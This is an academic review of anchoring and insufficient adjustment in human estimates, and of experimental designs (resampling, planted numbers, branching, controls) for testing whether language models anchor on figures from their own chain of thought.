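# Do Language Models Anchor on Their Own Intermediate Figures? Self-Generated Anchors and Insufficient Adjustment in Chain-of-Thought Estimates

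## Anchoring in people and the question it raises about language models

Anchoring is the tendency to make an estimate too close to a number considered beforehand, called the *anchor*. Psychologists have studied the effect for half a century, mostly by giving people an arbitrary value and measuring how it shifts their guesses, but one of the first demonstrations used no outside number. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 and the other saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1. Both products equal 40,320, but the median estimate was 512 in the first group and 2,250 in the second.

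In five seconds, a student can do a few multiplications and then has to guess. Working from the left, the product of the first four factors is 24 in the rising sequence and 1,680 in the falling one. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that the students started from a partial product like these, knew the answer had to be larger, and adjusted upwards by too little. That would explain why both groups guessed far too low (by a factor of about 79 for the rising sequence and 18 for the falling one) and why the group with the smaller partial products guessed lower. But nobody recorded the partial products, so the students' anchors are inferred from two medians, and much of the later argument about anchoring depends on similar inferences.

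The better-known experiment from the same paper used a wheel of fortune. Tversky and Kahneman spun it in front of their participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, and then asked for an estimate. Participants who saw 10 gave a median of 25, and those who saw 65 gave a median of 45. A wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so nothing could justify the 20-point gap. (Divide that gap by the 55 points between the anchors and the result is about 0.36. This is the anchoring index, on which 0 means no pull and 1 means that the answer moves one for one with the anchor.)

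The wheel gave people a *supplied anchor*, which comes from someone else, such as an experimenter or the writer of a prompt. The students at the blackboard had a *self-generated anchor*, which the person or model making the estimate produces. Tversky and Kahneman attributed both results to *insufficient adjustment*, which means moving from the anchor in the right direction but stopping before the best estimate.

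Language models now generate many numbers of their own. A model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. Its *chain of thought* is the text it writes while working towards an answer, and one written instance is a *reasoning trace*. A *reasoning model* is one that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. When a question calls for a number, the chain of thought usually contains several *intermediate figures*, which are any numbers the model writes there before the final answer. These figures serve different purposes. If someone asks for the weight of a full school bus, the trace may multiply 50 children by 35 kilograms, which are inputs to a calculation. It may mention that a family car weighs about a tonne and a half, which is a known reference value. It may also contain "perhaps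 9 tonnes", which is a *provisional estimate*, a first attempt at the answer that the model then revises or keeps.

The final answer should depend on the inputs, since more children make a heavier bus. It is harder to say how much it should depend on the car, and harder still to say how much it should depend on the provisional estimate. A first attempt may already reflect all the information the model has, in which case staying close to it is not a mistake. The human case has the same complication. A partial product is an input to a calculation, and it distorted the students' estimates at the blackboard only because, if Tversky and Kahneman were right, the students treated it as something like a provisional estimate.

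### Starting from a value one knows to be wrong

By 2001 psychologists were close to agreeing that people do not adjust from anchors at all, and that anchors must influence estimates in some other way. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich objected that the experiments behind this consensus had studied the wrong anchors, because nearly all of them gave participants a number. They instead wrote questions for which people would come up with their own number.

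Two of these questions became the standard examples, and Epley and Gilovich (2012) open a book chapter with the same title by asking in what year George Washington was elected President and what the freezing point of vodka is. Few people know the answers, but most Americans know that the United States declared independence in 1776 and that Washington's election came later. They also know that water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. So they start from a figure they know to be wrong and adjust it. Other questions in the set have similar starting points, such as 212 degrees for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, nine months for an elephant's gestation, and fifty for the number of American states in 1840.

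The 2001 article contains three studies. In the first, participants described how they had arrived at their answers, and they mentioned adjusting only when the anchor was self-generated. Self-reports are weak evidence by themselves, so the other two studies tried to interfere with the process. Some participants nodded while they answered and others shook their heads. People associate nodding with acceptance, so someone who is adjusting step by step should accept a value sooner while nodding and stop nearer the anchor. Participants who nodded did stop nearer the anchor than those who shook their heads, but only when the anchor was self-generated.

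Like Tversky and Kahneman, the experimenters in these studies could not observe the anchor directly. They asked participants whether they knew the relevant figure and dropped those who did not, about a fifth of the sample in one of the 2001 studies. The results therefore describe people who knew the expected starting point, but nobody observed them using it.

Evidence that people adjust from an anchor does not show that they adjust too little. Epley and Gilovich tested whether they do in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) by comparing people's estimates with the true answers and with the estimates of people who had started from different anchors. Adjustment was insufficient by both measures. The first comparison alone could reflect ignorance, since someone may sincerely believe that vodka freezes just below 32 degrees. Ignorance is a less complete explanation if people who start from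 different anchors also reach different estimates.

*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) proposed that adjustment falls short because people stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who would accept any year between 1780 and 1795 for Washington's election, and who starts from 1776, moves up to 1780 and stops. A person with the same beliefs who starts from a date after 1795 would come down to 1795. Both stop at the near edge of the plausible range, though the best estimate is probably somewhere in the middle. In support of this explanation, estimates from self-generated anchors lay in the half of the plausible range nearer to the anchor. Further experiments in the article indicated that people adjusted more when they were both able and willing to look for a more accurate answer.

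This explanation is attractive because it requires only that people settle for a plausible value. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) instead attributes insufficient adjustment, at least in part, to a reluctance to go to extremes. Near-edge stopping also cannot explain why anchors already inside the plausible range pull estimates. Such an anchor should pass the first check, so no adjustment should begin.

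### The rival account

The main alternative to adjustment is *selective accessibility*, which Strack and Mussweiler proposed in 1997 in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. On this account, an anchor works by bringing matching knowledge to mind, and people don't move away from it in steps. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles will consider whether it might be about 1,200 miles long. This calls up facts that fit, perhaps the states the river doesn't touch or a map on which it looked modest. When the person is asked for an actual estimate a moment later, those facts are the easiest to recall, so the estimate comes out low.

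Paying people for accuracy seemed to be a way to tell the two accounts apart. If people stop adjusting because they don't want to make more effort, a reward for accuracy should make them continue and weaken the anchor's effect. For decades experimenters offered such rewards with supplied anchors and found little or no effect, but Epley and Gilovich found that incentives did increase adjustment from self-generated anchors. The field came to explain supplied anchors by selective accessibility and self-generated ones by adjustment.

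*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) argued that the division between self-generated and provided anchors rested on a confusion. It suggested that the two differ because people know which way to adjust from 1776 but not from the number on a wheel. Suppose someone guessing the number of hairs on a buffalo starts from 500,000 and settles on 520,000. Paying them for accuracy gives them no reason to go higher, since their first adjustment may have been too large or in the wrong direction. They will put the extra effort into reconsidering that adjustment, which will sometimes move them back towards the anchor.

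Their first study asked people whether they had adjusted their estimates far enough from an anchor. For the distance from Detroit to Phoenix, with an anchor of 1,200 miles, 27% thought they had adjusted too little when they did not know which direction to adjust, and 51% thought so when the experimenters had told them. In the second study, 249 undergraduates answered ten questions with supplied anchors, some with a chance to win $100 for accuracy. The prize weakened the effect of the anchor on all ten questions when participants knew the direction, but had no reliable effect when they did not. Knowing the direction also weakened anchoring by itself, with an average anchoring index of 0.32 for participants who knew it and 0.51 for those who did not.

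Their last study provides the most informative comparison for self-generated anchors. Some participants estimated the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, and others the average body temperature of a bobcat. Simmons and colleagues expected both groups to start from normal human temperature, 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit, and kept the 225 people who knew that figure, said they had used it and had not looked up the answer. Both groups therefore generated the same anchor, but only the first could be sure in which direction to adjust. Participants could then revise their estimates for a prize. The human-temperature group moved further from the anchor by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the bobcat group moved back towards it by about a fifth. These are small shifts on a single pair of questions, so the study can't support a general theory alone. But it agrees with the results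 for supplied anchors, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-generated anchors are special because effort always weakens their influence.

Simmons and colleagues did not think they had refuted selective accessibility. The two accounts are compatible, since an anchor may bring matching facts to mind and the same person may then adjust effortfully from it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, which tracked people's eyes and pupils. When shown an anchor, their 97 participants searched pictures and product reviews faster and dwelt on them less, as expected if they were looking for confirmation. Signs of extra effort appeared only when the task was to estimate prices, and one of the two signs, pupil size, was marginal. In a second experiment with 31 people, anchors further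 from the truth produced larger adjustments and slower answers, which seems consistent with gradual adjustment. The evidence is suggestive, but quick searching and wide pupils each have more than one possible cause.

### What survived replication

Much of the case for adjustment depended on factors that are supposed to increase or decrease it, and several of these, including forewarning, have done badly in later tests. In a 2005 study of 48 people at a train station in the Boston area, Epley and Gilovich found that a warning about anchoring increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but not from supplied ones. Smith and Norris, in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the study three times with the original questions, on 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one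 sample, had no effect in another and decreased it in the third. Across the three samples combined, which had about twelve times as many people as the original study, it had no effect.

The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-research organisation, gives a similar picture of the 2006 article. Its page on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two replications. A replication of the forewarning study failed. The other, from 2024, tested forewarning, mental load and people's taste for effortful thinking. The atlas records its outcome as mixed because the anchoring effects were robust, but the factors expected to strengthen or weaken them did not do so reliably.

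Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) challenged the adjustment process most directly, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They first made the theory precise enough to falsify. In their version, a person starts at the anchor and makes jumps of a certain length in one direction, pausing after each, up to some maximum number of jumps. The total adjustment at any moment is the number of completed jumps times their length, so someone who is stopped early should end nearer the anchor. They tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants, and none supported it.

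In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, half of them under a two-minute limit. High anchors produced estimates about 1,570 kilometres longer than low ones, a very large effect, but the time limit did not reliably increase it. Each anchor came with a hint that the river was longer or shorter than the stated figure, so participants knew which way to adjust. Uncertainty about direction, the factor in Simmons and colleagues' theory, therefore can't explain why the limit had no reliable effect. However, most of the hurried group finished only 12 to 17 rivers in a median of 124 seconds, while nearly everyone in the other group finished all 30 in a median of 266. This is roughly 7 to 10 seconds per river with the limit and 9 without it, so it is not clear that the limit reduced the thinking about each river at all.

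The second study did set a time limit for each question, from 4 to 22 seconds, and asked for distances between cities on a visual scale. People moved past the true value, away from the anchor, so there was no ordinary anchoring effect for time pressure to strengthen. The third study, in which people chose between two possible counts of letters in a grid, produced no anchoring either. The fourth combined classic questions with a time limit on each one, and found a clear anchoring effect but no effect of time. Röseler and colleagues concluded that psychologists should discard the present version of the adjustment model, though they still regard some model of adjustment as the best hope for explaining anchoring. They also consider the rival account, selective accessibility, falsified because earlier attempts to confirm it failed. They treat the distinction between supplied and self-generated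 anchors as obsolete, citing Simmons and colleagues among their reasons, but all four of their studies used supplied anchors, so they didn't test people who start from a figure they come up with themselves, such as 1776.

Supplied anchors pull estimates, at least when people type in a number in the usual way, and that finding is about as secure as any in the psychology of judgment. It also seems safe to say that people who face a question like the one about Washington often start from a known value, say that they did, and give an estimate too close to it. The explanation is much less secure. It is doubtful that warnings or extra effort reliably reduce the pull of a self-generated anchor, and the idea that people adjust in one direction until they run out of time or patience has failed its most explicit test. The claim that self-generated and supplied anchors involve two different mental processes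 has also lost most of its support. The remaining difference is practical, since people who choose their own starting point generally know whether the answer is above or below it.

### Stopping early as a sensible use of effort

In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder and three colleagues (2017) asked whether stopping early, treated above as a failing, might be reasonable. Thinking takes valuable time, so a person who kept adjusting until the anchor had no effect might use more time than the improvement in the answer justified.

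The model behind this borrows the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm from statistics. A person has beliefs about which values are more probable, and an estimate that starts at the anchor. At each step, the person considers a small random change to the estimate. If the new value is more probable than the current one, the person adopts it. If it is less probable, the person adopts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so a value half as probable is adopted half the time. The anchor still has a large effect after a few steps, but after very many it no longer matters, and the estimate behaves like a random draw from the person's beliefs. Because changes can go either way, the model does not require a known direction, unlike the one-way adjustment that Röseler and colleagues tested.

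On average, each step removes a fixed proportion of the error that remains (strictly, of an upper limit on it), and each step takes the same amount of time. The gains therefore shrink while the price stays put. Write *E* for the starting error, *r* for the share of it that survives a step and *c* for the cost of a step. The total cost of stopping after *t* steps is

*E* × *r*^*t* + *c* × *t*

and the sensible number of steps is the one that makes this sum smallest.

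Suppose the error starts at 100, each step of thinking removes 20% of what remains, and each step carries a penalty of 5, in the same units as the error. The first step reduces the error by 20, the second by 16 and the third by 12.8. The seventh reduces it by about 5.2, slightly more than the penalty, but an eighth would reduce it by only about 4.2. It is therefore best to stop after seven steps, when the remaining error is about 21 and the total of error and penalties is about 56. Another seven steps would bring the error below 5 but raise the total to about 74. If the penalty were 2 per step, it would be best to stop after eleven steps, with an error of about 9. If it were 10, it would be best to stop after four, with an error of about 41.

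In Lieder's model, people fix the number of adjustment steps in advance, choosing the number that works best on average across the problems they meet. Seven steps then leave about a fifth of any starting error, 21 out of 100 or 42 out of 200, so the final bias grows in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the truth. People in this model stop because further improvement isn't worth the effort, whereas in Epley and Gilovich's account they stop when they reach a value they find acceptable.

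Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the trade-off between time and accuracy. Participants saw a timetable, the time a fictitious commuter reached the stop, and ten examples of earlier departures, and they predicted when the commuter's bus would leave. Some rounds deducted points for every second of thought, and some deducted points for every unit of error. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate an anchor and the share of the distance from it to the truth that people had covered. The time penalty cut this share from 50.7% to 31.0%, and the error penalty raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. People covered 57.8% of the distance when only error was penalized and 19.6% when only time was. A second experiment, with supplied anchors, found the same two effects.

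That is what the theory requires, but nobody in the first experiment was asked for a starting value. The researchers analyzed only 24 people and inferred an anchor, a delay of about seven and a half minutes, from the fact that people overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones. This tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones is called *central compression*, and it can occur with or without an anchor. Even a perfect forecaster would have shown some of it here, because the computer drew each departure at random and no one can foresee that today's bus will be unusually late. The effect of the charges is harder to explain away, but people in a hurry may have read less off the screen and fallen back on a typical delay. Lieder and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure whether people generated anchors or only answered as if they had.

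### From spoken report to written trace

The question is whether a language model's final numeric answer is pulled towards figures it wrote earlier in its chain of thought, as people's answers seem to be pulled towards a familiar date such as 1776 or the partial result of a multiplication. Models seem at first to be better subjects than people, because a reasoning trace records each figure, such as "perhaps 9 tonnes", and every later revision in order. The human studies had to guess at the self-generated anchor or ask about it afterwards.

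Read this way, a trace resembles the spoken reports that Epley and Gilovich collected in 2001. It also resembles the written records from a later experiment that Röseler and colleagues describe, in which people in a price negotiation wrote down every step of their adjustment, and the steps ran in one direction and grew smaller. But people who must list steps will produce them, and they may have reached the answer another way. This concern is stronger for a trace, because a model does a large amount of computation between tokens that never appears as text, and it may in effect have arrived at a number before writing any. The provisional estimate and the final answer would then agree because both came from the same source, without the first influencing the second. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a chain of thought shows what determined the answer, and there is no reason to assume that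 a trace is faithful.

A person who says "I started from 1776" is describing thinking that has already happened, but when a model writes 1776, that token becomes part of the text from which it computes everything that follows. A written figure can therefore have an effect whether or not it played any part in the computation that produced it. Both human mechanisms have a rough counterpart in models. The model might revise its figure in steps and stop too soon, in which case a longer trace should help. Or the figure might make considerations consistent with it more likely in the sentences that follow, as in selective accessibility, and a longer trace could then just add more of them.

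The human findings also apply less neatly to language models than the word "anchor" suggests. Epley and Gilovich's participants started from values they knew were too high or too low. A provisional estimate is normally a best guess, and anyone who knew it was too high or too low would already have changed it. If Simmons and colleagues are right, there is no reason to expect further thought to move such an estimate away from its starting value. The trade-off between effort and accuracy doesn't automatically apply to models either, because further steps are a burden for a model only if its training discourages long outputs or its output length is limited.

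Unlike with a student at a blackboard, researchers can stop a model's trace after the fourth factor, replace 24 with 1,680, and let the model continue from there.

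## How to tell a biased estimate from a reasoned one

Suppose a researcher makes that replacement, 1,680 for 24, and the model then multiplies correctly by 5, 6, 7 and 8. It will answer 2,822,400 instead of 40,320. The answer is 70 times larger because the figure in the trace is 70 times larger. The model has made no error of judgment, since a product should depend on its factors and the researcher introduced the only mistake.

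A number can influence an estimate without biasing it. To call the influence a bias, we have to say how much influence the number should have had. Arithmetic determines this for an input to a calculation, and a number from a wheel of fortune should have no influence, but the right amount is harder to judge for a provisional estimate.

The same problem affects experiments with supplied anchors. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B an anchor before asking it for a quantity. The median anchoring index was 0.000 for general-knowledge quantities. When the quantity concerned an invented commodity, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model roughly returned the anchor. The anchor was the only relevant information the model had in that case. As Bose points out, using it may be rational, so the high index is not clear evidence of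 bias. A quantity the model has only partial information about would be more informative, but Bose has not yet tested one.

### How much weight a first estimate deserves

Statistics has a standard rule for combining two estimates of the same quantity. Assume that both are right on average and that their errors are independent. Let *a* be the standard deviation of the first estimate (roughly, the typical size of its error) and *b* that of the later one. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives the first estimate a weight of

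*b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

and gives the rest to the later one. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by its squared standard deviation, and the rule amounts to weighting each estimate in proportion to its precision.

If the first estimate has a standard deviation of 20 and the later one has 10, the best weight for the first is 100/(400 + 100), or 0.2. The combination then has a standard deviation of about 8.9, slightly better than the later estimate alone. Any weight above 0.2 is excess pull. A small excess does little harm, but at a weight of 0.4 the combination is only as accurate as the later estimate, and at 0.5 its standard deviation is 11.2, which is worse than ignoring the first estimate.

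People often give their own judgments too much weight. In the experiments of *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants combined their own judgments with an adviser's and trusted their own more than the difference in accuracy justified. On average, they missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from the advice. They had feedback on every trial, and in one experiment the researchers also told them how they compared with the adviser, so a lack of information does not explain this excess trust.

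Language models can also give an earlier figure too little weight. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared three models with an ideal Bayesian observer, who combines old and new evidence exactly as probability theory requires. After a long record of tosses and sixteen new ones, the observer would give the old proportion a weight of 0.78 in predicting the next toss. The models gave it between 0.50 and 0.65. The old proportion came from a record, not from the models' own reasoning, so this is not direct evidence about provisional estimates. But a researcher who assumed that the old proportion deserved no weight would have reported strong anchoring in models that were giving it too little.

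Precision weighting may explain part of human anchoring. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* describes a model by Turner and Schley in which people average their own noisy estimate with a noisy estimate based on the anchor, giving more weight to the less noisy one. If that is right, people whose estimates follow a number from a wheel of fortune may be combining their information sensibly, and their mistake is to treat that number as information.

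The simple rule assumes independent errors, but the errors in a model's successive estimates are unlikely to be independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters hundreds of rough-estimation questions, and each model answered each question about 350 times. Across questions, the errors of two separate answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so most of a model's error on a question recurred in every answer.

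If *r* is the correlation between the two errors, the weight that the first estimate deserves becomes

(*b*² − *r* × *a* × *b*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2 × *r* × *a* × *b*)

If the first estimate has a standard deviation of 20, the later one has a standard deviation of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 100 − 100 and the first estimate should get no weight. This happens when the later estimate already uses all the useful information in the first. If a model writes "perhaps 9 tonnes", then works through the same considerations more carefully and arrives at 12, there may be no good reason to move back towards 9. But if the two estimates are equally precise, each should get half the weight, whatever the correlation between their errors, as long as it is below 1.

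Accuracy is also a poor test for anchoring, because a model's estimates share error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged thirty answers from one model, the error fell by a median of only 1.7%. A model that always kept its first figure would therefore be nearly as accurate as one that weighted two such figures perfectly. Detecting excess pull requires measuring how far the answer moves when the figure changes.

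### The anchoring index in raw and logarithmic form

The usual measure comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, published in 1995. They first asked a calibration group for estimates without any anchor. They then set the low and high anchors for everyone else at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that the anchors were far apart but still within the range of what people might say unprompted. In its raw form, which *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment* writes out with medians, the index is

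(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The logarithmic form replaces each of these four values with its logarithm, so it compares ratios instead of the raw form's differences. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) calculates it separately for each question.

Suppose a model has to estimate the number of seats in a theatre that has 900. In some traces, its first figure is 300 and its final answer is 600. In others, its first figure is 2,700 and its final answer is 1,350.

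- Raw index: (1,350 − 600) / (2,700 − 300) = 750 / 2,400 = 0.31
- Log index: ln(1,350 / 600) / ln(2,700 / 300) = 0.81 / 2.20 = 0.37

The model doubled its low figure of 300 seats and halved its high figure of 2,700, but it needed to triple the first and divide the second by three to reach the true value of 900. On a logarithmic scale, each adjustment covers ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the distance to the truth and leaves 37%, the same as the log index. Counted in seats, the model covered half the distance from 300 and three quarters of the distance from 2,700, so the raw index combines two unequal shortfalls.

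The log form is generally better for quantities that people and models get wrong by a factor of two or ten, while the raw form suits percentages and marks out of ten. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* argues that taking logarithms changes the original data and distorts the result. But the raw form isn't neutral either, because the high anchor dominates it when the anchors are this far apart.

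The log index and the remaining distance agree in this example only because the final answers lie evenly on either side of the true value. If both answers were twice as large, at 1,200 and 2,700, the log index would still be 0.37, but the traces that began at 300 would have gone past the true value, and those that began at 2,700 would not have moved at all. The index measures how far apart the answers remain after starting from different figures, and can be calculated without knowing the true value. The share of the distance covered depends on the true value and is affected by every other source of error as well as anchoring.

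A one-sided version of the index measures the effects of high and low anchors separately, since they can differ. It takes the median estimate after one anchor, subtracts the median of a control group that saw no anchor, and divides by the distance between the anchor and that control median. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, high anchors moved people's estimates more than low ones did, probably because the quantities could not fall below zero.

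None of these versions shows by itself whether the pull is excessive. If an experimenter picked 300 and 2,700 at random, they should get no weight, and the whole pull of 0.37 is excessive. If they were genuine first estimates with twice the standard deviation of independent later ones (on the logarithmic scale), they should get a weight of 0.2, and the excess is 0.17. If they were as precise as the later estimates, they should get a weight of 0.5, and the model relied on them too little.

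Different kinds of behaviour can also produce the same average. In a variant of the toss experiment in *Same Answer, Different Future*, two models read a summary of the earlier tosses and then saw new ones. When asked for an expected count, one model repeated the summary's proportion unchanged in 36% of its answers and the other in 74%, and both used the new tosses in at least some of the rest. A model that copied its first figure in 37% of traces and ignored it in the others would have the same average log index as one that always stopped 37% short, and a median could hide most of the copying. Researchers should look at the full spread of answers before describing a model as adjusting too little.

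*Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* found that the effect grew as the anchors moved away from people's first estimates and levelled off when the distance reached 60% to 80%. Anchoring indices from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the anchors were similarly far from the first estimates. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* found anchoring on 14 of 18 questions, but none of its four ways of scoring an individual's susceptibility was reliable, and three had negative reliability. A single trace from a model gives even less to judge by than one person's set of answers.

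### Why agreement between first and final figures proves little

The easiest way to study self-generated anchors is to collect many traces and check whether high provisional estimates go with high final answers. They almost certainly will, but that isn't enough to show anchoring, because both may come from the same belief.

Suppose the model's belief is a single value that varies from trace to trace with a standard deviation of 2. The provisional estimate is that value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the final answer is the same value plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The two figures will correlate at 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and a line fitted through them will also have a slope of 0.8. Someone who read that slope as an anchoring index would report very strong anchoring, even though changing the provisional estimate would not change the final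 answer.

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the two answers whose errors correlated at 0.906 came from separate runs, so neither could have influenced the other. If they had appeared at the beginning and end of one trace, they would have looked like a clear case of anchoring.

An intermediate figure can come before the final estimate without influencing it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model decide whether job candidates should get an interview. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a negative decision 99% of the time, but writing it had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it. A provisional estimate near the end of a trace may likewise have little effect on the final one.

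### Four ways to study a number in a trace

A researcher can do better than correlation by controlling what comes before the number. The four designs below differ mainly in this respect.

| Design | What stays the same | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across traces | Nothing, or only the question | Whether first figures predict final answers | One belief may produce both figures |
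| Planted number | The text before the number | Whether a number in that place changes the answer | The model did not produce the number |
| Resampling the whole trace | The question | How much first figures and final answers vary from run to run | The text before the number varies too |
| Branching | The text before the number | Whether a number that the model might have written changes the answer | It covers only numbers that the model is reasonably likely to write |

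Resampling the whole trace means running the same question many times from the start. This removes differences between questions and shows whether a model's first figures are scattered or nearly always the same. However, a run that begins with 2,700 seats may also have described a larger theatre, and that description, rather than the first figure, could explain the high final answer. Resampling is therefore more useful as preparation for the other designs than as a test of anchoring.

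A researcher can test experimentally whether an intermediate figure affects the answer by stopping the trace, writing 300 in one copy and 2,700 in another, and letting the model continue. Any systematic difference between the answers must come from the planted number. But the researcher chose that number, so strictly speaking it is a supplied anchor, placed in the trace instead of the prompt.

This matters because models do not treat inserted text exactly like their own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token while processing replies to the same 20 prompts. Each of five models was less uncertain on its own replies than on any other model's. The gap was largest in the biggest models, and a version of Llama that had not been trained to act as an assistant did not show it. When asked, models could also report that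 someone else had written the beginning of their reply.

A model may give less weight to a planted 2,700 that doesn't fit what it had been writing, and the experiment would then understate the effect of a number the model reached on its own. Macar and colleagues found such a difference when they inserted sentences into traces about decisions, though the pattern was less clear in mathematics.

Branching keeps the experimental control and lets the model supply the numbers. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed the procedure with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They generated one response and recorded the likely alternatives at each token, deliberately leaving out words that the model would hardly ever choose. They then kept the text before that token, added one of the alternatives, and had the model continue many times. In their example, a question about the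 British head of state, a trace that says the year is 2021 leads to Queen Elizabeth and one that says 2024 leads to King Charles.

For an estimate, the researcher would stop the theatre trace just before the first figure and let the model finish the number, say, two hundred times. The model should generate the whole number each time, because a token such as "2" could begin 27 or 2,700. Following Jacowitz and Kahneman, the low and high figures could be the 15th and 85th percentiles of these first figures. The researcher would then sample a set of continuations from each figure and use the median final answers to calculate the anchoring index.

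This avoids both of the main problems. The model generated every figure in that context, so each one is self-generated in the strict sense. The text before the figure is the same in every case, so whatever belief the model had formed by then is also the same. The random choice of number serves the same purpose as random assignment in a clinical trial.

Branching also has limits. If a model writes 900 nearly every time, there is no contrast to study. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that an improbable token makes a model less certain about what follows, so a rarely sampled figure might behave somewhat like an inserted number. A model that begins with 2,700 in one branch may also write 300 two sentences later, which would blur the difference between branches. Macar and colleagues often saw models return to an idea after its removal.

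How much weight the drawn number should get depends on what the later reasoning can access. Chance alone decides whether a branch contains 300 or 2,700. If the later reasoning has full access to the belief behind the number, the draw adds no information about the theatre, and the final answer should ignore it. But if the model can only produce another noisy figure from the same belief, averaging the two will cancel some of the noise, and the drawn number should get half the weight when they are equally noisy. An index of 0.4 from branching would therefore be hard to interpret without an independent measure of how noisy the later estimate is.

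### Controls

The most direct way to get that measure is to ask the same model the same question in several new conversations, giving it the same facts but no provisional estimate and allowing a similar amount of reasoning. The spread of the answers shows how precise a later estimate is when the model hasn't been exposed to the first figure. Their median can also serve as the control value in the one-sided index. These answers are independent only of the first figure, so they still share any error the model makes every time it answers the question.

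If an irrelevant number shifts an estimate, no argument about precision can justify the shift. Jhang set anchors at one and a half times the true value and at the true value divided by one and a half. Some prompts presented them as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and others presented the same numbers as coming from a reliable reference source. Subtracting the index for the random numbers from the index for the sourced ones shows how far a model distinguishes between them. A small difference is ambiguous because, as Jhang notes, a model that knows the answer may reasonably ignore both. The equivalent test in a trace would be to mention 2,700 as the theatre's telephone extension and see whether the estimate of its seats rose, which would indicate bias.

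Provisional estimates usually appear alongside other facts, so the traces being compared must contain the same facts and partial results and differ only in the estimate. If the trace with 2,700 mentions three balconies and the trace with 300 mentions none, the final answers should differ even without anchoring. Branching keeps the text before the number identical, but the continuations can still diverge after it. To explain a difference in the answers, a researcher has to check whether the model recalled different facts or used the same facts and stopped adjusting at a different figure.

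The last control checks for central compression, which can look just like insufficient adjustment. Suppose the true value is 900 million, and a model starts from 300 million and finishes at 500 million. It seems to have adjusted too little. But all 15 of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models underestimated large quantities without any anchor, so this model might have answered 500 million whatever its first figure was. Fresh answers, produced without that figure, would show whether this is the case. Compression is less of a problem for the two-sided index than for the share of the distance covered, because the index compares answers from high and low starting figures on the same question, and compression affects both.

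### One anchoring test in 2,430 versions

Even a study with the right controls involves many choices that could reasonably have been made differently. To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an anchoring test on nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families. The test used three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or neither), three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five estimation questions, and two rules for outliers. Combined with the nine models, these give 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index.

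The indices ran from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro gives the typical human range as 0.3 to 0.6. By choosing which specifications to report, a researcher could have concluded that language models anchor as people do, that they do not anchor, or that they anchor in reverse. The reported results could even have covered several models and looked like a robustness check.

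The range is not a good measure of how strongly models anchor. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether the effect is real. Extreme values are likely among so many indices, especially because each comes from a single question. The two outlier rules are different ways of analysing the same responses, so there are 1,215 distinct experimental conditions. The test also used only supplied anchors, not figures that the models wrote while reasoning.

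Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their choice of models, prompts and analysis before collecting data, or commit in advance to a set of specifications and report every result. This matters more for reasoning traces, which require choices that a test with supplied anchors does not. Researchers must decide which of several figures counts as the provisional estimate, whether "somewhere between 500 and 1,000" is one figure or two, and what to do with traces that contain no estimate before the final answer. If they decide after seeing which first figures lie closest to the final answers, they can make the traces look anchored even if the first figure had no effect.

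## Experiments with numbers supplied in the prompt

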